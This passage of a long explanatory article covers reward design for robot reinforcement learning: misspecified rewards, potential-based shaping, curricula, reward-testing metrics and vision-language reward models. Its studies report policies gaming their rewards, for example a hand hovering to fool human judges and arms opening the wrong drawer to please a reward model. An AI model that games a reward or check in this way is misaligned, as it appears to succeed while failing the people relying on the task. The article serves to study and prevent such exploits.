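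When the discount factor was changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so they agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. Other changes to the discount factor and to the learning rate, which controls how quickly the agent adjusts its estimates, gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people. Five of the six pairwise correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

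One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and deducted a point otherwise. In a repeat with 1,000 agents per setting, agents avoided hunger for roughly 43 to 51 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 2 to 10 steps with 0.99.

With only ten agents per reward, chance differences between runs may also have pulled the rank correlations towards zero, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher. However, the large repeat rules out chance as the explanation for the biggest differences. An engineer who changes the algorithm after weeks of tuning may have to tune the reward again.

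#### What experts did in an hour

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Most were doctoral students, and all had experience of reinforcement learning research or had taken an in-depth course. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

In the end, 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The researchers checked this by calculating the best behaviour under each reward, so poor training did not cause the failures. While 83% of participants had a reward that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, only 47% had one that also worked when they were in opposite corners.

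Every available algorithm could learn from the simplest reward, a sparse one given only for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

Many participants also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. The researchers retested the rewards each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a final choice as overfitted if another of that person's rewards did clearly better with at least one of the three. This was true for 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed the easier test. One participant abandoned a reward that kept an agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode and chose one that, with the same algorithm, kept it free of hunger for 0.2 steps.

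The bar for "clearly better" was fairly low, at a gain of about four steps in a 200-step episode. The participants may also have chosen rewards that worked well with their own algorithm, but the researchers tested them with a different one. The result is therefore better evidence that how well a reward works depends on the algorithm than that the participants chose poorly.

#### Rating each moment separately

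As they worked, 83% of the participants described ranking situations from best to worst and assigning rewards in that order. This method can fail because training maximises the total reward over an episode, and a mediocre situation that continues can earn more than a good one that is hard to reach.

One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best behaviour under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

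By a rough calculation, the agent earns more by staying at the water, about 0.18 points per step, than by going back and forth to eat. If food and water are nine steps apart, a round trip earns about 10 points for ten steps of eating, but the agent loses 9 walking thirsty to the water and earns 2.7 walking back. That averages 0.13 per step, or less if it gets thirsty again on the way. The agent has the same incentive as a robot arm that collects a contact reward without lifting the object.

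Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. Even recognizing this didn't always help. One said that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The study used one toy task and a one-hour limit, so the 53% failure rate is not an estimate for professional robotics. Engineers have more time, but a robot's reward usually has many more than four numbers.

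#### Published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues found similar problems in published research on self-driving cars. All eight author teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Knox's team also compared the returns for a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards they could check, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

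In a stricter comparison, they calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score better than driving under each reward. For all nine rewards, that crash rate was higher than the reviewers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. For the strictest, it was 2,000 times higher. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where crashing matters less.

A large crash penalty can teach a car that is still learning not to move at all, because it crashes often, just as failed lifts can teach an arm to stop trying. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it as the car improves.

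They found no spectacular loopholes in these papers, and they think designers had already noticed and removed them during trial and error. Trial and error helps, but it removes only the faults that designers see. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes some arithmetic and no training, yet it exposed a fault in most of the rewards.

### Is "days or weeks" accurate?

The most direct evidence is an estimate by Hwangbo and colleagues that designing and tuning the reward and starting positions for walking took about two days for someone who understood both the task and reinforcement learning. Fall recovery took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was as simple as the other tasks, but the team had to revise the reward several times to prevent hard impacts and dangerously fast leg movements. The developer had no previous experience with real robots.

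These are the researchers' own estimates, and they cover the whole design process, not the diagnosis of one fault. The bottle project's logs were published on 5 and 14 August 2026, but its two weeks include building the simulation and developing new abilities. Frizza's log describes many repairs but omits how long they took. Ratner and colleagues measured time in a controlled study, but their participants never had to wait for training.

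In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) call manual reward design "slow, brittle, and dominated by trial-and-error" and cite Booth and colleagues. The Booth study is good evidence of trial and error but provides little evidence of slowness, since each session lasted an hour.

The clearest evidence that work by hand can be faster comes from OpenAI, whose researchers took two hours to write a reward that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The backflip worked, though it was less elegant than one learned from human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The reward was a short formula based on the robot's rotation, height and speed, and anyone watching could see whether the robot had flipped. The robot also didn't have to grip anything, which avoided many of the contact problems that delayed Frizza and the bottle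 project.

None of these sources measured the time from first symptom to working repair, so "days or weeks" is a plausible range, not a measured average. That range fits tasks that involve contact, several faults and runs lasting hours. For a simple task with short runs, an afternoon may be enough. Faster simulators reduce the waiting, so human judgement then takes up more of the time, and recent systems try to reduce that too. In *ENPIRE* (2026), for example, an AI agent builds the reward after a person has set its requirements and recorded a few minutes of successes and failures.

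## Which changes to the reward or the training stop the exploit?

Once an engineer knows why the arm touches the cube without lifting it, they can choose a repair that fits the cause and work out many of the repair's effects on paper before training again.

### Changing the reward formula

In the misspecified version of the worked example, completing a lift at step 60 ends the episode and earns a bonus of $B = 5$. The engineer could raise the bonus, or reward only the first contact in each episode instead of every step of contact.

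| Reward | Touches until the end | Lifts the cube | Knocks the cube away | Success rate at which trying to lift breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact at every step, $B = 5$ | 20 | 15 | 5 | none |
| Contact at every step, $B = 70$ | 20 | 80 | 5 | 20% |
| First contact only, $B = 5$ | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 0% |

A larger bonus makes lifting the best behaviour, but a policy early in training that succeeds 5% of the time would need a bonus above 295 before trying to lift was worthwhile. A bonus that large also increases the effect of any error in the success test. If a cube thrown past the height threshold counts as a lift, throwing it earns as much as lifting it. If the episode continued after the bonus, the arm could put the cube down and lift it again to collect the bonus again.

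Another option is to reward only the first contact. The arm then loses no reward when an attempt fails, because it has already earned its 0.25 and cannot earn more by staying. However, this also leaves it with no incentive to keep its fingers near the cube after the first touch. The engineer should also add an input to the policy that records whether the arm has earned the contact reward, since otherwise two situations that look identical to the policy can have different rewards.

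If the code makes the contact reward available again whenever the fingers leave the cube, an arm that taps the cube every other step earns 10 points, nearly twice as much as one that touches it once and lifts it. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), gives the example of a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball and "vibrates" against it without ever trying to score.

Neither change prevents the arm from raising the cube without gripping it. To prevent that, the engineer can reward height only while the hand is holding the cube. With $B = 70$, an arm that throws the cube past the threshold at step 60 earns 80 points if the bonus depends only on height. If the bonus also requires two opposing fingers to be pressing on the cube, the throw earns only the 10 points from earlier contact, which is less than the arm would earn by just touching the cube. This condition doesn't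 help when the bonus is too small, because with $B = 5$ lifting the cube in a proper grip still earns less than touching it.

Popov and colleagues used a condition of this kind in their brick-stacking reward: the smooth term for carrying the brick applied only while the arm had grasped it. This works only if the test for a grasp is accurate. Pinching the upper edge of a tilted cube between two fingers while its lower edge stayed on the table could satisfy both a two-finger contact test and a height test at the cube's centre. Measuring the height of the cube's lowest point would rule this out. Each added condition also makes the reward rarer, so an arm that is still learning has less to learn from.

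### Potential-based shaping

A more general repair, which came out of failures in which a robot could collect a progress reward repeatedly, is to penalise the robot as much for losing progress as it is rewarded for making it. Klassen (2016), in slides for a talk on the method, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. If the penalty for riding away had equalled the reward for riding back, a full circle would have earned no net reward.

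Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a formula. The engineer chooses a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to every state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added rewards contribute

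$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big].$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy does not affect the starting state, $s_0$. If the engineer sets $\Phi$ to zero for every state in which an episode can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does. Every policy's average return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

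Adding potential-based terms to a reward keeps all policies in the same order. If the original reward correctly measures success, the combined reward therefore meets the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues set for an unhackable proxy.

#### The worked example with a potential

Suppose the engineer replaces the contact reward with a potential of 5 while the gripper is touching the cube and 0 otherwise, with $B = 5$ and no discounting. The arm receives 5 points when it first touches the cube, nothing while it holds on, and −5 when it loses contact or the episode ends. Touching the cube or knocking it away therefore earns 0 in total, while lifting it earns 5. Repeated tapping also earns 0, because each new contact only returns the points lost when the last one ended. With a discount factor of 0.95, the arm loses 0.25 points for each step it holds on, since 0.95 × 5 − 5 = −0.25.

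The final deduction is easy to leave out, because the code must set the potential to zero even if the fingers are still on the cube. Without it, touching the cube until time runs out earns 5, lifting it earns 10 and knocking it away earns 0. Trying to lift then earns more on average than touching only if the arm succeeds more than half the time.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the mistake of keeping the potentials when an episode ends changes the best policy. One goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the worthless goal scores 1,000 and the useful one 110.

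Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have this form, it may make a worse policy earn the most, and the engineer cannot rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Such rewards are not always harmful. In the original worked example, for instance, a perfect lift still earns the most.

#### Why the arm may still not lift

The guarantee is about which policy is best, but training may never find that policy. With the contact potential, touching and failed attempts both return 0, so the arm no longer loses reward by trying to lift, but it also gains none until an attempt succeeds. In the earlier example of random exploration, a hand already around the cube lifted it by chance only once in 400 attempts.

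Even a success can be hard to recognise, because on the step that completes the lift, the arm gains the bonus of 5 and loses the potential of 5, for a net reward of zero. The arm benefits by avoiding a loss of 5 points later, when time would have run out.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as using it to set the algorithm's initial estimates of future reward. The potential therefore acts as a starting guess that experience can correct. A guess that contact is valuable brings the hand to the cube sooner, but it contains no information about lifting. The engineer can add that information by making the potential rise with the cube's height, so that the arm earns points for each millimetre gained and loses them if the cube drops. Klassen notes that the ideal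 potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would go on to earn from it, although an engineer who already knew that total for every state would have little need to train the robot.

In practice, potential-based reward terms seem to help mostly with tuning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared them with ordinary terms on a simulated humanoid and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes in their scale. That could save more time than faster learning would, since an engineer tuning by hand has to retrain the robot to test each new weight.

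Potentials can also make exploration bonuses safer. These bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the agent may pursue them instead of its task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted such bonuses into potential-based form. In two small grid-world tasks, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a poorer policy and sometimes sped up training.

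### Giving the arm more practice at lifting

If a scripted lift already earns more reward than touching the object, the reward may not need to change. The engineer can instead change the training so that the arm lifts the object more often while it learns.

Popov and colleagues tested this with a sparse reward that the arm received only for a finished stack of bricks. The arm learned nothing from this reward when every episode started with both bricks on the table. They first started some episodes with a brick already in the gripper. This improved the results with all three of their denser rewards, but the arm still made no progress with the sparse one.

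They then started episodes at points all along successful attempts. A controller that could already stack the bricks ran for a random number of steps, up to the number it was expected to need for the whole task, and the learning policy then took over for 50 steps. This time the sparse reward was enough, and policies from every seed learned to stack reliably within 1 million steps, equivalent to less than an hour of practice on 16 arms. Without these starting points, learning the full task had required the most detailed dense reward and up to 10 million steps.

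The difference probably comes from how far each start was from something the arm could already do. When an episode begins a movement or two before success, the arm can reach the reward by moving at random. When an episode begins slightly earlier, the arm only has to reach a position it has already learned to handle. With just two kinds of start, the arm had to learn the entire grasp with no reward along the way.

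This method needs a person or a controller that can already do at least part of the task. It also can't correct a misspecified reward.

#### Demonstrations and curricula

Recent systems have made the same approach much more efficient. *FlashRFCL* needs only one demonstration per task, and the assembly policy of Zhang and colleagues learned from many episodes that began partway through the task. Both results are from simulation.

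A curriculum makes the task harder in stages, and it can vary something other than the starting position, such as the bottle's mass in Classmethod's project. An engineer could also raise the penalty for dropping the cube as the arm improves, as Knox and colleagues suggested for crash penalties. The final penalty must still be small enough that lifting the cube is the best behaviour.

#### Auxiliary tasks

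In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (2020), Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues kept the lift reward sparse and gave the robot other tasks to practise. Its arm faced a small basket containing a coloured block. The arm received the lift reward only if its touch sensor was on while the gripper was at least 15 cm up.

The researchers also trained separate policies to change simple sensor readings. Four of these policies moved the block's colour up, down, left or right in the camera image. In the experiments on a real arm, two more turned the touch sensor on or off. During each episode, the robot switched between these policies and the lifting policy, and the lifting policy learned from the whole episode.

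The simulated arm learned to lift only with the auxiliary tasks, reaching its final performance after about 4,000 episodes on each of 64 simulated arms. It learned faster with a conventional dense reward, but that reward required the block's exact position. A single real arm learned to lift reliably in about 9,000 episodes, or roughly six days.

The lifting policy's return never included the auxiliary rewards, so a policy that earned a lot by pushing the block around could waste practice time but could not make pushing more valuable than lifting.

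The auxiliary policies found exploits of their own. In one version, the robot earned a reward when the colour moved in the right direction but lost nothing when it moved back. It learned to wave the gripper in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. Subtracting points for backward movement removed the incentive because the gains and losses over a full cycle then cancelled, as they do in potential-based shaping.

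### Making false signals harder to exploit

If the contact flag is on while the hand hovers beside the cube, more training will only reinforce the hovering. The engineer has to fix the flag or combine it with another signal that fails for different reasons.

Hertweck and colleagues' lift test combines touch with the height of the gripper, which the robot can calculate from its joint angles. Neither is enough alone, because the gripper can rise empty and the fingers can touch a block that stays in the basket. But the test doesn't measure the height of the block. If the fingers could set off the touch sensor by pressing against each other, the robot could earn the reward by closing its empty gripper and raising it. The researchers do not report this happening, and an engineer could quickly check for it by scripting that movement.

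Suppose two signals are each wrong for one random movement in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong together for only one movement in 10,000. The rate may be much higher for a trained arm, because training makes any movement that earns a false reward more common. Two signals may also share a source of error. A contact test based on distance and a height test will both be wrong if they use the same faulty estimate of the cube's position.

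Each reward term is therefore worth rechecking separately as the policy changes. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, say that they did this regularly to prevent exploitation, although they don't describe the checks. Their robot arm had to tip up a box that was too wide to grip, by pushing it against a wall, so that another gripper could grasp it. One reward term increased with the angle of the box and another with the hand's closeness to the box.

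Here tilting was the goal, but the angle term alone would have rewarded the arm for tilting the box too far, so the researchers ended any episode in which the angle passed 45 degrees. Training took about an hour on an ordinary processor, and the policy worked on a real arm.

### Testing a reward between training runs

Scoring a few known behaviours shows whether a reward puts them in the right order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks recorded behaviours from best to worst, and a program ranks the same behaviours by their returns. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

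$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

The ranking can include policies with mixed results. Suppose an engineer ranks four arms from best to worst: one that always lifts the cube, one that lifts it half the time and otherwise knocks it away, one that only touches it, and one that always knocks it away.

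| Bonus | Always lifts | Lifts half the time | Only touches | Always knocks the cube away | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 30 | 17.5 | 20 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 70 | 80 | 42.5 | 20 | 5 | 1.00 |

If the engineer left out the arm that lifts half the time, a bonus of 20 would also score 1.00, and the engineer would not see how strongly that bonus discourages an arm that is still learning.

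Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, using a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues had used. Participants chose one reward from each pair of ready-made rewards, with a ranking of 12 recorded episodes as a guide. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings.

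The ranking came from the task metric, so participants had a perfectly consistent expert to follow, and they did not have to write a reward themselves.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. All 11 could see the returns for 15 pairs of recorded landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient after each change to the weights. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

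The groups were very small. For the five people without the coefficient, the published average and standard error imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient saved little work, since participants who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Participants could make that many changes only because none required a training run.

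The researchers then had a program learn the weights from 148 of the expert's preferences. The resulting rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the task's standard hand-written reward.

A reward can have a high coefficient and still be exploitable, because the coefficient is calculated only from the behaviours in the ranking. If nobody has recorded an arm tilting the cube onto its edge, for example, tilting could earn as much as lifting without lowering the coefficient.

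#### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, addressed situations that the designer never considered. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes that the designer chose it because it worked in the training environment. If $\tilde{r}$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the true one, then

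$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V},$$

where $V$ is the average true return of the behaviour that $\tilde{r}$ produces in training, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Working backwards from this gives a range of plausible true rewards. The robot then chooses actions that do well even under the worst of them.

The experiments used a grid world in which the designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally would drive across lava if that was the shortest route. Training contained no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The cautious robot therefore mostly avoided lava.

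In a version meant to represent reward hacking, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but afterwards some lava registered as the target on one sensor and not the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

Such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. The method would not help the arm with $B = 5$, because that reward already produces touching in the training environment. The method assumes the designer was satisfied with the behaviour there, so it would treat touching as intended.

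*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of inference to find problems while a designer can still correct them. After the designer writes each version of the reward, a program chooses a new scene in which the designer's next revision should reveal the most about the true reward. The designer sees what the robot would do there and revises the reward. For a lifting arm, the scenes might vary the cube's size, weight and position.

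In the study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. They revised their rewards over four rounds, using scenes chosen by the new method, at random, or by how close the obstacles were. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in scenes the designers had not seen. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

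The simulated car was simple enough for a planner to calculate its best route under each candidate reward. The same procedure would be impractical for an arm that needs hours of training for every reward, and He and Dragan leave open how to combine it efficiently with reinforcement learning.

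## Does judging success from camera images remove the problem?

Judging success from camera images does not remove the problem, because the robot then earns its reward by looking successful, and training can exploit a judge's mistakes just as it exploits a faulty contact flag. The judge can be a person or a reward model, a trained network that scores the robot's behaviour, usually from images and a written instruction. An engineer could still choose this method because anyone watching a video can usually see whether a robot has picked up a cube, while a reliable formula for a grasp can take days to write. Nobody has to choose a height threshold or a contact test, and the method also works on a real workbench, where the cube's exact position is unknown.

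### Human judges

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human preferences. The robot starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program finds the reward function that best fits the choices so far, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on that reward. As the robot improves, the person compares more pairs, mainly those for which the program's predictions are least certain. One robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices.

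The usual way to fit such a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

If people prefer clip A nine times out of ten, the best fit puts $R_A$ about 2.2 points above $R_B$. The fit uses only the choices, so any mistakes people make when choosing carry over into the learned reward.

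In the same project, the simulated hand mentioned earlier hovered between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. Each time people preferred such a clip, the predicted reward for hovering there rose, and training made the hovering more common. This was a measurement error by human viewers instead of a contact sensor, and the robot didn't have to touch the object to earn the reward.

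The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped viewers judge depth. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the change. The fix relied on someone noticing that the hand was empty. Extra cameras are another option. *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* attributes unreliable judgements of fine manipulation to single-view images and introduces a reward model that uses several views.

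### Comparing two photographs

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a much simpler automatic check. Seven real arms practised picking objects out of bins. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and a camera photographed the bin. The arm then opened its gripper to drop whatever it was holding, and the camera took a second picture. If enough pixels had changed, the system counted the change as an object falling into the bin and gave the arm a reward of 1.

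An arm that only touched an object would earn no reward, because opening an empty gripper leaves the bin unchanged. The hand could not hide the object either, because the arm moved out of view first. After about 600,000 practice grasps, the policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on unfamiliar objects.

Kalashnikov and colleagues examined 28 apparent misses and found that 3 were real grasps. They suggest that the test can fail to detect small objects because they change few pixels. This kind of error withholds a reward the robot should have received, so a policy can't exploit it, though it could discourage the policy from picking up small objects. The published check covered only the apparent misses. An object that rolled between the two pictures could in principle produce a false success, and the researchers do not report how often this happened.

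The test also accepts any object, which is fine for emptying a bin. But if the instruction is to put the red cup on a tray, the judge has to match the words "red cup" to the right object in the image.

### Reward models that use instructions

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to score a video of a whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). Most available recordings show successes, so they made artificial failures from them. They paired some videos with a different instruction, so that a recording of a pepper going into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They cut other videos off before the robot had finished. When they trained their smaller model without these failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a benchmark of 2,831 episodes.

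They then used the larger model as the reward for a real arm. Each policy had 20 test attempts per task.

| Reward used in training | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a similar model trained on more than a million recordings, many of them failures. It estimates the robot's progress and the probability of success at every frame. Its training data included videos played partly backwards, so that progress is undone, and videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress is zero. On a real arm, using Robometer as the reward raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward.

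Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward, which often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The false success ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

In these experiments, the starting policies already succeeded some of the time. *SOLE-R1* reports a harder test, in which policies began with random movements and had to learn 40 tasks from a reward model alone. With Robometer or RoboReward as the reward model, the policies almost never succeeded outside one set of simulated tasks. A reward model can therefore be good enough to improve a partly trained policy but not to train one from scratch.

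### High scores without success

General-purpose models did slightly better in the same test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, produced policies with at least 50% success on 7 and 5 of the 40 tasks, respectively, compared with 24 for the specially trained SOLE-R1. The general-purpose models failed mainly through reward hacking.

All the models made similar mistakes. They missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when the gripper was only close to an object or lined up with it. This last mistake is the visual equivalent of a grasp reward that a robot can earn by touching an object without lifting it. Including examples of poor behaviour in the training data seems to help, since a version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert videos and simple reversals of them was much easier to exploit.

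Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues saw the same pattern in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) when they asked Qwen3-VL, an open model, whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg.

The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often reported success as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

Their repair rewrites the instruction before training begins. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program tests each one on clips cut from a few demonstrations. The program scores a wording by

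$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones it correctly accepts. The small weight puts the emphasis on avoiding false successes. It also means that a wording under which the model never reports success scores 1.00, the same as one that rejects 99% of unfinished clips and accepts every finished one. To avoid getting stuck on such useless wordings, Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from several starting points.

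The new instructions led to better policies in simulation and also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. But the unfinished clips all come from successful demonstrations, so none show a robot hiding the object or moving the wrong one, and the search cannot test a wording against those failures.

An engineer who compares the reward with the true success rate would notice a policy that scores well and never succeeds. The problem is much harder to see when the same reward also teaches the robot to do the task.

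### When success and the exploit rise together

In *CriticHack*'s main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it started partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer opening if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

The researchers began with a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it for another 5,040 episodes. The only reward came at the end of each episode and was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the arm had succeeded. For comparison, they repeated the training with a reward for how far the middle drawer had opened, which the simulator measured exactly. They did five training runs with each reward and tested every resulting policy on 512 episodes. They then tested the policies from three of the runs with each reward on a real arm, without further training,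 for a total of 120 trials per reward.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9 points. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points, while the change in wrong-drawer openings was within the margin of error. The runs differed only in the reward, so the reward caused the difference. Training with RoboReward also raised both success, by 5.9 points, and wrong-drawer openings, by 11.6 points.

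On the real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer openings, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

#### Why two standard checks passed

Before trusting a reward model, engineers commonly check that it separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

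The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Between successes and wrong-drawer openings alone, it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise:

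$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

The researchers also rescored recorded episodes with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the scores dropped almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those in which it had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not reflect whether the arm had opened the correct drawer.

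This is surprising because Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer on mismatched instructions to prevent such errors. But they drew the mismatched pairs from their whole dataset, so many pairs probably differed in action or setting as well as object. *CriticHack* recommends adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

#### Why both outcomes become more common

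Methods that improve an existing policy usually keep it fairly close to its starting behaviour. Suppose that outcome $i$ has a score of $r_i$ and makes up a share $q_i$ of episodes before training and $p_i$ afterwards. A standard way to describe the training is that it maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new shares are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The shares must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ equals the same constant, $\lambda$:

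$$r_i - \beta \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \beta = \lambda.$$

Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Training therefore multiplies each outcome's share by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose 17% of episodes are successes with a score of 0.8, 14% are wrong-drawer openings with a score of 0.75, and 69% are other failures with a score of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the three products are

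$$0.17\,e^{1.6} \approx 0.842, \qquad 0.14\,e^{1.5} \approx 0.627, \qquad 0.69\,e^{0.4} \approx 1.029.$$

Dividing each by their total gives about 34% successes, 25% wrong-drawer openings and 41% other failures. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer openings both rise as the share of other failures falls, even though the reward model ranks successes first.

When the optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average for all episodes. That average is about 0.38 here, so opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores lower than a success. Similarly, if a reward model gave 0.5 to an arm that touched a cube without lifting it, and most early attempts scored 0.2, training could at first make both touching and lifting more common.

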